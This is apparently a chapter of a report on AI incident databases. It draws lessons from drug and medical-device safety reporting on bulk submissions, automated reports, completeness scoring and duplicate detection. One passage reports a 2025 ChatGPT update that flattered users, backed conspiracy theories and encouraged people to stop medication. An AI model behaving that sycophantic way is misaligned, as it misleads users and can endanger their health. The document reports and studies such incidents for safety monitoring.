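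A better second list would come from sources that do not depend on the press, such as insurers, hospitals or a regulator. California's collision files are one such list. An analyst could match them to AIID's incidents crash by crash and calculate directly what share of the collisions AIID had captured, at least for one technology in one state.

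## Automated and mass-submitted reports

If an insurer or regulator gave its files to an AI incident database, they would fill some of the gaps, but they would also make the database's totals jump that year, even if AI systems had become no more dangerous. Drug and device regulators have had this problem with four kinds of report: events that manufacturers file in bulk, reports that software drafts from health records, claims from lawsuits, and complaints that programs extract from social media.

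### Ten thousand stapler failures

Surgical staplers cut tissue and seal it with staples. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was assisting at an appendix operation when the stapler locked up. He later searched MAUDE, the FDA's public device database, and found nothing. Yet when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

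KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reported that for nearly two decades the FDA had let some manufacturers bypass the public MAUDE database under a programme called alternative summary reporting. A company with an exemption sent the agency a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every quarter, half-year or year, and the public could not see it. In 2016 the internal database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while MAUDE received 84, less than 1% of the total.

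The programme had a sensible purpose. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed it, recalled that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. A spreadsheet made it easier to spot a new problem or a sudden rise in reports. But few people outside the agency knew the spreadsheets existed, and even Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until 2017, had never heard of them. The reporters found the programme by searching public records for passing references to exemptions and then questioning the FDA for months.

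In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, put the number of exemptions since 1997 at 108. In June 2019, Shuren announced that the agency had revoked the last exemptions, held by 13 manufacturers, and had published the data.

KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the release. The FDA's own total, according to MedTech Dive, was more than six million reports. Part of the difference is probably because the reporters counted each report number once, although some companies had used the same number for several events.

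Neither total is a count of injured patients. Blood glucose meters (2.4 million) and dental implants (2.1 million) make up almost four-fifths of the 5.7 million, and common problems with the meters included wrong messages and loss of power. Millions of Americans use a glucose meter several times a day, so a large count is unsurprising. The spreadsheets also left out what happened to the patients, so readers cannot tell a nuisance from an injury. The programme was supposed to accept deaths only for certain heart valves, but the reporters found 59 deaths that should not have been there, and only eight of those seemed to have been revised later.

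Ending an exemption distorts the public count in the other direction. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien makes staplers and staples, reported about 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries to MAUDE in 2015. In 2018, with the exemption gone, it reported 11,000. Much of the increase probably came from a change in where the company sent its reports rather than from more problems with staples.

### One row, many events

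The FDA still accepts summaries. Its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* describes a scheme, begun in 2018, that lets a manufacturer send one summary each quarter for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. Each summary includes the number of malfunctions and appears in MAUDE. Manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries individually. According to KFF Health News, 87% of device types were eligible when the scheme replaced the old one.

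RAPS's *FDA extends malfunction summary reporting program* quotes the FDA as expecting summaries to cut the number of reports from manufacturers by about two-thirds. Suppose a company's device malfunctions 900 times every quarter and, after joining the program, the company sends 300 reports about those malfunctions. An analyst who counts each report as one malfunction would wrongly conclude that the device had become three times as reliable.

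MAUDE now has fields that prevent this mistake. They mark a report as a summary, give the number of events it covers and identify any exemption. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* explains that companies used to put this information in the free text. The agency has filled in the new fields for older MAUDE records too. Adding up the event numbers instead of counting the rows gives 900 again. But the searchable database may omit exempted reports from before June 2019, which the FDA keeps in separate files, so an analysis of trends across that date needs both the database and those files.

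Some summaries do cover deaths. The FDA lets certain manufacturers summarise data from registries that medical societies keep to track patients with a particular implant. KFF Health News found that in the years before the 2019 reforms, Edwards Lifesciences reported more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve this way, with up to 297 in a single filing. The company reasonably argued that summaries avoid duplicates, since a registry and a hospital may both report the same death. Registries also remove patients' identities, so a manufacturer often cannot tell whether it has already reported a death. In MAUDE, reports drawn from registries, health records and insurance claims now carry a recognisable exemption code.

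Companies may also file reports in bulk without an exemption when they fall behind. AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) reports that 9.1% of the manufacturer reports in one study arrived more than 180 days after the event. Alexander Everhart, who led the study, noticed that companies tended to send a large proportion of their late reports in a single month. Plotting the reports by event date removes the false surge, as it does for the Balkan frauds in AIID, but it always makes the most recent months look too safe because their late reports have not arrived yet.

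### Reports that start in a health record

Software can report events that a busy doctor would not. *Secondary use of electronic health record data* (2010) describes ASTER, a trial that gave 26 American clinicians a tool for this between December 2008 and May 2009. When a doctor stopped a patient's drug, the software prompted the doctor to say whether a side effect was the reason. If it was, the software filled in most of a report from the patient's record and sent it to the FDA. The doctor's share of the work took under a minute, compared with 34 minutes for a faxed report, according to *MIHARI project, a preceding study of MID-NET*, a Japanese study that summarises the results. Of the doctors who took part, 91% had reported nothing in the previous year. A fifth of the reports described serious reactions.

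The reports were less useful than they looked. *Quality assessment of spontaneous triggered adverse event reports* (Brajovic, Piazza-Hepp and colleagues, 2012), which examined them for the FDA, found that age, sex and other facts that software can easily copy were present and relevant. But a proper description of the reaction, dates showing that it followed the drug, and the relevant laboratory results were often missing or contradictory. The Japanese summary says that every report contained laboratory data, which is compatible with this finding because a report can include the wrong test, such as a potassium level when the suspected reaction was liver damage. Most of the reactions were also already on the drugs' labels, so the reports did more to confirm known risks than to reveal new ones.

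*Advanced Clinical Decision Support for Vaccine Adverse Event Detection and Reporting* (Baker, Kaelber and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of a more automatic system at MetroHealth, a network of hospitals and clinics in Ohio. The software, ESP-VAERS, checked each patient's record for up to six weeks after a vaccination for new diagnoses, marked changes in blood tests and new allergies. When it found one, it sent the clinician a message with a prepared report to confirm or reject. If the diagnosis was severe or very likely to be a vaccine reaction, the software submitted the report even if nobody replied.

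| Eight months at MetroHealth | Number |
|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 91,622 |
| Messages to clinicians | 1,385 |
| Messages opened | 1,304 |
| Messages answered | 209 |
| Reports that clinicians confirmed | 16 |
| Reports that the software sent by itself | 16 |

In the comparison period before the trial, MetroHealth's clinicians sent three reports for 274,080 vaccinations. The rate rose from 1.1 to 34.9 reports per 100,000 vaccinations. Baker and colleagues estimate that the odds of a report rose 30-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5 to 95.5, which is wide because there were only three earlier reports. Vaccines in Ohio had not become 30 times as dangerous, but if every American hospital had switched on such a system in the same year, the national count would have made it look roughly as though vaccines had.

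The clinicians' judgement kept the rise from being far larger. They rejected 193 of the 209 messages they answered, or 92%. If the software had submitted every message as a report, the rate would have been about 1,500 per 100,000, nearly 1,400 times the old one, and most of those reports would probably have described coincidences. But 1,160 messages got neither an answer nor an automatic report, and some of them concerned seizures. If clinicians had confirmed those at the same rate as the ones they answered, VAERS would have received about 89 more reports. The number of missed reports is probably lower, since people are more likely to answer a message that seems important.

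Clinicians confirmed 16 of the 32 reports and added comments to 15 of those. The confirmed reports described events such as seizures, facial paralysis and fluid around the lungs. The other 16 were submitted automatically from diagnoses that a clinician had already coded as reactions to immunisation, and included fevers, rashes and fussiness. An analyst looking for unknown dangers would want to read the confirmed reports first, but could identify them only if the database recorded how each report was submitted.

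Clinicians called the message helpful in more than half of their responses and found the number of messages appropriate in 79%. Those figures leave out clinicians who did not respond and may have been more annoyed. In *Harnessing Electronic Health Records to Enhance Reporting*, Yih, Klompas and colleagues (2019) describe a later version with fewer false alarms, which they prepared for MetroHealth and a second network, Cambridge Health Alliance.

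### Claims from lawsuits

Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, lawyers send 2.5% of the FAERS reports that name a type of reporter. Panajotovikj and Mestres found smaller shares in VigiBase and the Japanese database. Lawyers mostly report on the few products they are suing over, so their share can be much higher for a single drug. For example, if a drug has 400 reports from doctors and patients and a law firm forwards 1,200 clients' claims, the firm's reports make up three-quarters of the total.

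Traces of mass submission show up when analysts separate reports by who sent them. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that digestive system tumours made up a larger share of lawyers' reports after 2015 than before, by 3.4 percentage points in FAERS and 4.9 in VigiBase. They suggest that lawsuits over proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, may explain the rise in VigiBase. The claims may well be true, but counting them cannot show a change in how often the harm occurs, because the count depends on how many clients the law firms have found and when they file.

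This method misses some of the effect, because a patient who sees a law firm's advertisement and then reports a reaction personally is recorded in the database as a consumer.

Lawsuits over medical devices have also had the opposite effect, with many alleged injuries combined into one report. Pelvic mesh is a fabric-like implant that holds up organs, and thousands of patients have sued its makers. The FDA allowed the makers to file a single injury report with a spreadsheet of the alleged injuries attached, and one spreadsheet listed 1,175. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot covered about 1,400 alleged injuries in one report, some of them dating back to 2004, according to KFF Health News. For the month of filing, a count of reports would show one injury and a count of alleged injuries would show about 1,400, but neither is the number of people the robot injured that month.

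### Complaints on social media

People describe side effects online that they would never mention to a regulator, so drug companies and regulators hoped that software could find drug risks sooner by searching these posts. WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, companies and universities, tested the idea broadly. Ola Caster and colleagues published the results in 2018.

Researchers collected 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that mentioned the drugs in their main test, and a program extracted the drug and the symptom from each post. They then tested whether the usual statistical methods could use these posts to tell 200 validated safety signals from pairs of drugs and events with no known link. Each method's score was how often it ranked a real signal above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53, while VigiBase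 scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for the same period. At best, the posts gave an early warning of 16% of the signals, compared with 33% for VigiBase.

Social media clearly failed this test, although VigiBase did not do well either. Regulators and companies presumably found many of the 200 signals through conventional reports, which would favour VigiBase, and the program that read the posts was much cruder than a current language model. A better program would not fix every problem, because posts often lack a date, a dose or any sign that the writer took the drug, and popular posts get repeated. In its later recommendations, the project still considered social media potentially useful for narrow subjects such as drug misuse and medicines taken during pregnancy.

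*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) examines one well-known case in which informal complaints about AI succeeded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them, supporting conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault affected almost everybody at once and produced funny screenshots, so news of it spread quickly. Reddit accounts of people developing spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT drew no comparably decisive response. Dai and colleagues think this was partly because the problem was harder to fix and partly because Reddit presents such accounts as individual stories. Social media can reveal a sudden, widespread fault in one product, but that is an easier task than the one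 WEB-RADR set.

### Programs that read drug reports

In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), who both worked at the FDA, reviewed attempts to process FAERS reports by machine. FAERS was then receiving nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. Ball and Dal Pan compared programs by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant items that are flagged).

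In one company's tests, programs scored 0.91 at identifying the reporter's occupation but only 0.36 at finding the sentences that described the reaction. Another program, which decided whether an event was serious, scored between 0.76 and 0.79. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.76 would mean that the program missed 24 of every 100 serious events and that 24 of every 100 events it called serious were not. Missed events can hide a danger, and false ones make dangers harder to see. Ball and Dal Pan concluded that people still had to check the output.

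These programs predate today's language models, which would almost certainly read a report better. Deciding what the right answer is is a harder problem. *Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes a study in which three assessors judged whether a drug had caused the reported event. Even when the scale was reduced to two categories, all three agreed on only 61% of the reports. Even a better model cannot match all the assessors on reports where they disagree. The FDA's reviewers were willing to use software that finds duplicate reports, because they could easily check its suggestions, but they distrusted software that judged causes.

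### The same routes into AI databases

Only some of these problems have been documented in AI incident databases. The clearest is machine harvesting, which the OECD's AIM already relies on. Dai and colleagues point out that counting entries in AIM or AIID gives little more than approximate frequencies of news events by type and severity. One AIID entry they cite, about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, records how an organisation used a system but not how often the system fails.

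A change of model could also create a false trend in AIM. If a new model classified 10% more articles as incidents, the count would rise by about 10% even if the news had not changed. Ball and Dal Pan want programs that read drug reports to be revalidated after every retraining, and the same reasoning applies to AIM. The OECD could measure the effect of a change by running the old and new models on the same month of articles.

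Developers have begun disclosing incidents in bulk. The 20 visa applications from a model test, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, could go into a database as one incident or as 20. They could be dated to May and August, when they happened, or to October, when they were disclosed. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a longer record than a company that does neither. It is unknown how far such disclosures have already distorted the totals, but experience with MAUDE suggests recording the number of events, the dates they happened and that the developer supplied them.

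Complaint forms inside chatbots are still mostly a proposal. Dai and colleagues know of no mainstream system that collects individual reports about an AI product, combines them and acts on the result. They suggest, among other options, a button in the product that lets a user submit the conversation with a comment. A chatbot could also draft the complaint, much as ESP-VAERS drafted vaccine reports. The transcript would supply detail that a newspaper story lacks. But adding a button would probably increase the number of reports enormously, and a product with a prominent button would look worse than one whose users have to search for an address. A developer that runs its own reporting system can also define the subject narrowly or ignore the results.

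Fabricated submissions to incident databases are plausible too, since machine-written bug reports already burden software maintainers. AIID's editors would catch many of them because they look at the published source behind a submission, but their time is limited, and a script could produce thousands of submissions in an afternoon. AIM does not take submissions, so a forger would have to get a false story into the news sites it monitors. That is harder, but AIM has no editors to catch the story if it gets through.

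An account written by a language model can still be true. Someone harmed by a benefits algorithm who writes poor English may use a chatbot to explain what happened. Rejecting reports because they seem machine-written would therefore exclude real events, and probably more of those reported by people the databases already miss.

### What the safeguards can do

Recording how each report arrived takes little effort, and every later correction depends on it. The stapler figures show how large an error it can prevent, though nobody seems to have tested whether analysts use MAUDE's new fields. The record has to describe the route in enough detail to distinguish a single accident, a batch of test results and a summary of 500 complaints, even if all three came from a developer.

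Counting reports from each source separately shows whether a rise is general or comes from one source. Panajotovikj and Mestres made a similar comparison, but separated reports by product rather than by route. They found that VAERS received 70% of all its reports in the latest seven years, but without the COVID-19 vaccine reports, it takes 17 years to reach the same share. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be separate counts of news articles, developers' disclosures, users' complaints and official filings. An analyst could add these counts together after removing duplicates, but the total would change whenever the database added a new source.

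A limit on how many reports one sender can submit would stop a simple script. It would do little against a campaign that uses a thousand accounts, and it could delay a hospital with a real batch of injuries or a manufacturer clearing its backlog. No trial has weighed the abuse prevented against the real reports delayed. Holding an unusually large batch for review seems safer than refusing it, and the database could publish the size of the batch in the meantime.

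The evidence for human checking is stronger. At MetroHealth, it removed 92% of the alerts that clinicians answered, but 85% of the alerts went unanswered. Checking every report is therefore unrealistic for a database that receives many. Dai and colleagues list verifying only some reports as an option that takes less work.

Suppose a database receives 5,000 complaints through a new web form. Its editors investigate a random sample of 200 and find that 30 are fabricated. The estimated share of fabricated complaints is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%, so between 4,000 and 4,500 of the complaints are probably genuine. The sample corrects the total but does not identify the other fabricated complaints, so people who search the database will still find them. The editors also need a separate sample for each reporting route, because the error rate for web complaints does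 not measure the reliability of a hospital's files. A single error rate for the whole database would make the hospital look less reliable than it is and the web form more reliable.

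## Missing details and how completeness is scored

An editor who investigates a sample of complaints can confirm only those with details to check, and many genuine reports have few. Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026) write in *Vigi4Eudra-score* that the European drug database requires only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. A one-sentence report from the woman in Ohio whose face swelled while she was taking a blood-pressure tablet would meet that standard. But if it omits the dates, nobody can tell whether she took the tablet before the swelling began. If it also omits her age, a program looking for duplicates has little to match with her doctor's report of the same reaction.

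### Scoring a report by hand

Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, introduced the completeness score that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for VigiBase. Every report starts at 1, and each missing field reduces the score by a fixed proportion:

C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

P is the penalty for a missing field and is zero if the field is filled in. Three medically trained experts at the centre agreed on the penalties, based on how much each field matters to someone judging whether the drug caused the reaction. The table applies them to the two reports about the woman in Ohio, with some details invented.

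| Field | Penalty if missing | Doctor's report | Company's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first dose to reaction | 50% | Nine days | Missing (× 0.5) |
| Reason for treatment | 30% | High blood pressure | High blood pressure |
| Outcome | 30% | Recovered | Missing (× 0.7) |
| Sex | 30% | Female | Female |
| Age | 30%, or 10% if only an age group is given | 61 | "Adult" (× 0.9) |
| Dose | 10% | Missing (× 0.9) | Missing (× 0.9) |
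| Country | 10% | United States | United States |
| Reporter's occupation | 10% | Physician | Consumer |
| Type of report | 10% | Spontaneous | Spontaneous |
| Free-text comments | 10% | Present | Present |
| **Score** | | **0.90** | **0.28** |

Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. The doctor's report passes, and would still pass, with a score of 0.81, if one more of the 10% fields were missing. A report with every field empty scores 0.07. The penalties add up to 220%, so subtracting them instead of multiplying would give many poor reports a negative score.

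If a report names several suspected drugs, the program scores each pairing of drug and reaction separately and takes the average. Suppose the doctor also suspects a painkiller but doesn't know when the woman started it, why she took it or how much she took. That pairing scores 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.32, so the report's average falls from 0.90 to 0.61 even though the doctor has given the agency more information.

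A report can score highly even if the drug was probably not responsible, because timing that makes the drug an unlikely cause is scored the same as timing that points to it. The score also leaves out the free text, so "nine days later" is counted only if someone has entered it in the right field. Christ and colleagues took 94 German reports that people had scored individually and compared those scores with the ones from a version of vigiGrade for the European database. The two scores differed by at least 0.3 for 18 of the reports. The human assessors had read the free text and had scored only the main drug and reaction, which probably explains much of the difference.

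Some evidence suggests that the score reflects how useful a report is. Dubrall, Christ and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided*, looked at 479 German reports that assessors had judged one by one. Reports in which the assessors judged the drug at least a possible cause were more complete than those in which they could not judge the cause. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre also uses completeness as one factor in ranking possible new drug risks, according to its *vigiMethods*.

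### Who leaves fields empty

Bergvall and colleagues scored the completeness of the 3.3 million reports that entered VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012. The median score was 0.41, and only 13% of the reports were well documented. The share of well-documented reports was no higher in later samples. It was 11.3% for South African reports from 2017, according to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, and Christ and colleagues found 10.1% for German reports from the last quarter of 2021. Panajotovikj and Mestres found the patient's sex in only 53.8% of FAERS reports, excluding those about COVID-19 vaccines. Without that detail, the other 46% could score no higher than 0.7 on the vigiGrade scale.

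Doctors' reports were well documented in 24% of cases, pharmacists' in 16% and consumers' in 4%. In Denmark and Norway, however, more than half of the consumer reports were well documented, which suggests that patients can report well. Denmark's online form for patients was easy to use and focused on the key facts. Consumers everywhere were also slightly more likely than doctors to give the reason for treatment. Bergvall and colleagues could not separate reports that patients sent directly from those that passed through a drug company, and companies may account for some of the poor documentation. Choo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) found in *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports* that company reports in Malaysia averaged only 0.39. They suggest that companies may send whatever they have in order to meet a legal deadline.

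Italy had the highest share of well-documented reports, 65%, with a largely paper-based system. Staff at its regional centres contacted doctors and patients when a report lacked detail. More elaborate forms did not have the same effect. In VigiBase, 11% of reports in the newer and much more detailed electronic format were well documented, compared with 22% in the older format. The newer reports were also less likely to include the patient's age or the outcome. Yet 29% of reports entered through VigiFlow, the WHO programme's own online tool, were well documented, even though they used the same new format.

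### Faults that looked like careless reporting

A fault in how computers transmit reports can also lower scores. In 2011 the average score for American reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The international format uses the code 801 for an age in years, but the age units in the American files no longer complied with the format's rules, so VigiBase treated every age as missing. A missing age multiplies a score by 0.7, which would lower 0.45 to about 0.32, so this fault can explain most of the fall.

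In the same year, the centre noticed that Italian reports consistently lacked an outcome, so none could score above 0.7. After the centre told the Italian authorities, they sent all their reports again with outcomes included. Italy's first place in the ranking came after this correction.

Feedback worked in both cases, but the information already existed in Washington and Rome and had only been lost in transmission. Getting a doctor to supply a date that nobody wrote down is harder. Some published copies of drug databases leave out so many fields that nobody can calculate the completeness score from them, as happened in *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*.

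### Whether asking again helps

Sierra Leone made the most direct attempt to raise completeness. From June 2022, staff at its national centre checked every report for 11 required items and asked the reporter for any that were missing. The centre also set deadlines and trained health workers. *Quality of Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobials Improved* (Conteh, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) compared 566 reports from the five years before these changes with 59 from the 11 months after. The share of reports that were at least 90% complete rose from 44% to 80%. The share of patients listed as "recovering", with no final outcome, fell from 36% to 3%.

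The study had no comparison group, and the two sets of reports differ in ways that could affect completeness. Community health officers sent 3% of the earlier reports and 40% of the later ones. Conteh and colleagues also note that only 52 of the antimicrobial reports from the first period came from outside mass campaigns with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. A worker treating a whole village in a day has less time to fill in forms than one treating a single patient. The improvement in final outcomes is the most convincing result, because staff went back to find out what those outcomes were.

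Malaysia's average score rose from 0.47 in 2005–2009 to 0.79 in 2015–2019. During those years its drug safety centre grew from a handful of staff to 21, trained more reporters, replaced its database and connected it to the hospitals' pharmacy software. Choo and colleagues describe these changes as working together, but much of the rise may come from just two fields, the reason for treatment and the free text. Both were missing from practically all reports in the first period and present in more than 90% in recent years. Adding those two fields alone to every report would raise an average of 0.47 to about 0.75. Choo and colleagues do not say how much of that information was already in the original Malaysian reports, so it is unclear whether doctors started supplying more or the new system only passed more on.

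Training also seems to help. *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* compares 116 reports from before a course for doctors with 288 from after it. Completeness of the required items rose from 80.3% to 90.7%, and the share of reports that gave the date the patient stopped the drug rose from 62% to 85%.

Follow-up queries work only if people answer them. In one test in *Engaging Patients via Online Healthcare Fora*, researchers sent 39 requests to people who had mentioned a side effect on a patient forum. Eight agreed to answer questions, six did, and four of those six reports then had enough detail to assess, or about one for every ten requests. Health professionals may be more willing. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 16 of 19 Finnish health professionals who had received such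 queries said the queries did not affect their willingness to report. They wanted the questions soon after the report, while they still remembered the patient.

### AI-enabled medical devices

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices from MAUDE, the FDA's established device-reporting database. They judged that AI had possibly contributed to 108 of the events (25%), and that 148 reports (34%) had too little detail to tell. If AI did contribute to all 108, the share of events involving AI could still be anything from 25% to 60%, depending on the unclear reports. Excluding those reports gives 38%, but this assumes that AI played a part as often in the events with too little detail as in the others.

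*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) measured the missing fields in 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

| Missing field | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

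Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the 943 reports, so the figures largely reflect how two manufacturers fill in forms, and the gap may have little to do with AI. The glucose meter's maker had tried to get more information, but one user refused to troubleshoot and another never replied.

Some of the most useful facts have no field in these databases. An AI system can become less accurate when a hospital's patients change, or work badly for one group while doing well on average. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's malfunction categories do not fit such problems. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that regulators' naming systems also lack codes for AI, so researchers have to identify the relevant devices by hand.

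The software version can matter as much as the product's name. In 2021 a Johnson & Johnson unit added AI to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. A report that names TruDi but gives neither a version nor a date could describe the device with or without AI.

### What a news story leaves out

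A newspaper could report most of what happened to the man in Leeds who took a pharmacy chatbot's advice, but probably not which model ran the chatbot, exactly what he typed, or how many other customers got the same advice.

Those gaps make it impossible to establish the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three kinds, and the story from Leeds could fit any of them. The pharmacy may have given the chatbot poor standing instructions (a system factor), the chatbot may have retrieved a leaflet with the wrong dose (a contextual factor), or it may have found the right dose and misread it (a cognitive error). Each cause has a different remedy, and telling them apart would require the chatbot's logs.

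Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an AI agent used, and to give them to investigators on request. Public databases rarely contain these records, because nobody has to submit them and many are private. Even with full records, investigators may not be able to identify the cause of an incident. When OpenAI investigated why its model had begun flattering users in April 2025, it could say only that several changes may have combined to cause the problem.

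Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the basic fields of AIID and AIAAIC, leaving out AIID's optional taxonomies. Neither database had a field for the application's version or for the incident's severity or cause. They propose a common form with 30 fields, including the three missing ones, but none for prompts, logs or the number of people affected.

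Other proposals go further. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that mandatory reports include technical data and the severity of the harm. The OECD's common reporting framework, from the same year, has 29 criteria, some about the model and its data. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained what information the analysis should use. Experience with VigiBase's more detailed format suggests that many of these fields will stay empty unless someone follows up.

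AIID's taxonomy of technical failures lets annotators record an unconfirmed cause. A technology or failure can be marked as known if the sources establish it, or as potential if the annotators think it likely. For the incident in Leeds, they might record a chatbot as a known technology and a language model's invented answer as a potential failure. Analysts should count known and potential failures separately, because known failures leave out most of what journalists could not find out, and adding potential ones makes the total partly a measure of what annotators expect to go wrong.

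### A completeness score for AI incidents

No AI incident database is known to use a score like vigiGrade. The illustrative version below uses invented weights that follow vigiGrade's pattern.

| Field | Penalty if missing | Incident in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did, and when, relative to the harm | 50% | Present |
| Product and model version | 30% | Missing (× 0.7) |
| Input and output, from a log | 30% | Missing (× 0.7) |
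| Harm and outcome | 30% | Present |
| Number of people affected | 30% | Missing (× 0.7) |
| Purpose of the system | 10% | Present |
| Organisation using it | 10% | Present |
| Country | 10% | Present |
| Type of source | 10% | Present |
| Free-text account | 10% | Present |
| **Score** | | **0.34** |

If the man's daughter supplied the chat log, the score would rise to 0.49. The pharmacy chain would have to provide the other two items. An excellent newspaper investigation might therefore score 0.34, while a brief filing from a developer could score 1. An editor could use the score to decide what to ask and whom, but should not use it to rank sources by honesty, because a language model could fill in every field of a fabricated report.

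The list of fields would also have to vary with the type of system. Bergvall and colleagues left out whether a reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug, partly because a patient can't stop a vaccine that has already been given. Similarly, a biased credit model may have no single conversation to log and no clear moment of harm. To test the weights, a database's operators could ask several assessors whether they can identify the cause of each incident in a sample, then check whether the incidents the assessors can explain have higher scores.

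## Duplicate drug reports and the algorithms that find them

Missing details are one reason the FDA might fail to link the manufacturer's report about the woman in Ohio to her doctor's report. The database would then hold a duplicate, a second record of the same case.

### How one patient becomes several cases

Several people may report the same reaction without knowing about each other's reports. For *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports* (Tregunno, Fink and colleagues, 2014), the British, Danish and Spanish drug agencies checked suspected duplicates from their own countries and traced how they arose. Separate reporters, such as a doctor and a patient, caused 63% of the confirmed duplicates in Denmark, 38% in Spain and 26% in the UK.

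Follow-up reports can also create duplicates. If the doctor in Ohio writes again to say that the woman has recovered, the FDA should add this to the existing case, but someone may open a new one by mistake. Unlinked follow-ups caused 32% of the Spanish duplicates and 16% of the British ones. Another 35% of the British duplicates arose because a database update had changed the reference numbers of old cases. Some of these cases appeared only once in the British database but twice in VigiBase.

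Companies and regulators also copy reports from one another. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot, begun in 2018, that requires some companies to monitor the EU's drug safety database. A company that finds a competitor's report there may have to send it to the FDA, which may already have received it from the competitor.

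Cases published in medical journals are duplicated even more often, because every company that sells the drug may have to report them. Duplication among literature reports in FAERS ranged from 66% to 87% in early 2021, according to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024).

The same thing can happen when a patient takes drugs from several manufacturers. Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*, investigated 16 FAERS reports that seemed to link the cancer drug niraparib to a very rare lung disease. An earlier study had removed duplicates by identification number, which misses copies filed under different numbers. A program that compared the contents of the reports cut the total to six. Those six still shared the same niraparib batch number, treatment dates and seven suspected drugs. Niraparib's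 manufacturer had sent one, and the makers of other drugs had sent the rest. Schilder and colleagues work for GSK, which sells niraparib and has an interest in dismissing the link, but it is hard to see how six different patients could share all those details.

### Inside 237 sets of duplicates

Janiczak and colleagues examined 2,297 FAERS reports that the FDA had gathered for 12 safety reviews completed in 2020, each covering one drug or drug class and one kind of reaction. Two reviewers judged which reports described the same case, and another person settled their disagreements. They classified 901 reports (39%) as duplicates, in 237 sets.

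The FDA would want to keep one report from each set among the 901 reports. Removing the other 664 would leave 1,633 cases, so 29% of all the reports were surplus. At least half of the sets were pairs, but the largest contained 21 reports. The share of duplicates varied by topic, from none of the 101 reports in a urology review to 51 of the 54 in a review of an anti-infective drug. Drugs with dozens of competing versions tended to have more duplicates, but 31% of the reports about one rheumatology drug with a single version were also duplicates.

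The differences between duplicates and other reports fit the causes described above. Reports from outside the United States made up 82% of the duplicates and 37% of the other reports. Duplicates were also more likely to come from the medical literature (34% versus 11%) or from another regulator's database (42% versus 11%).

One might expect copies of a report to look alike, but the coded fields often differed.

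| Field | Sets in which all reports agreed |
|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Sex | 94% |
| Age | 89% |
| Suspected drugs | 70% |
| Other drugs taken | 62% |
| Outcome | 60% |
| Reaction terms | 29% |
| All seven fields | 16% |

A program that required agreement on all seven fields would therefore miss at least one report in 84% of the sets. The figures for age and sex include answers that reviewers found in the free text when a field was empty, which raised agreement by 14 percentage points for age and 12 for sex. Most of the disagreement over reactions probably comes from differences in coding, as in the two reports from Ohio.

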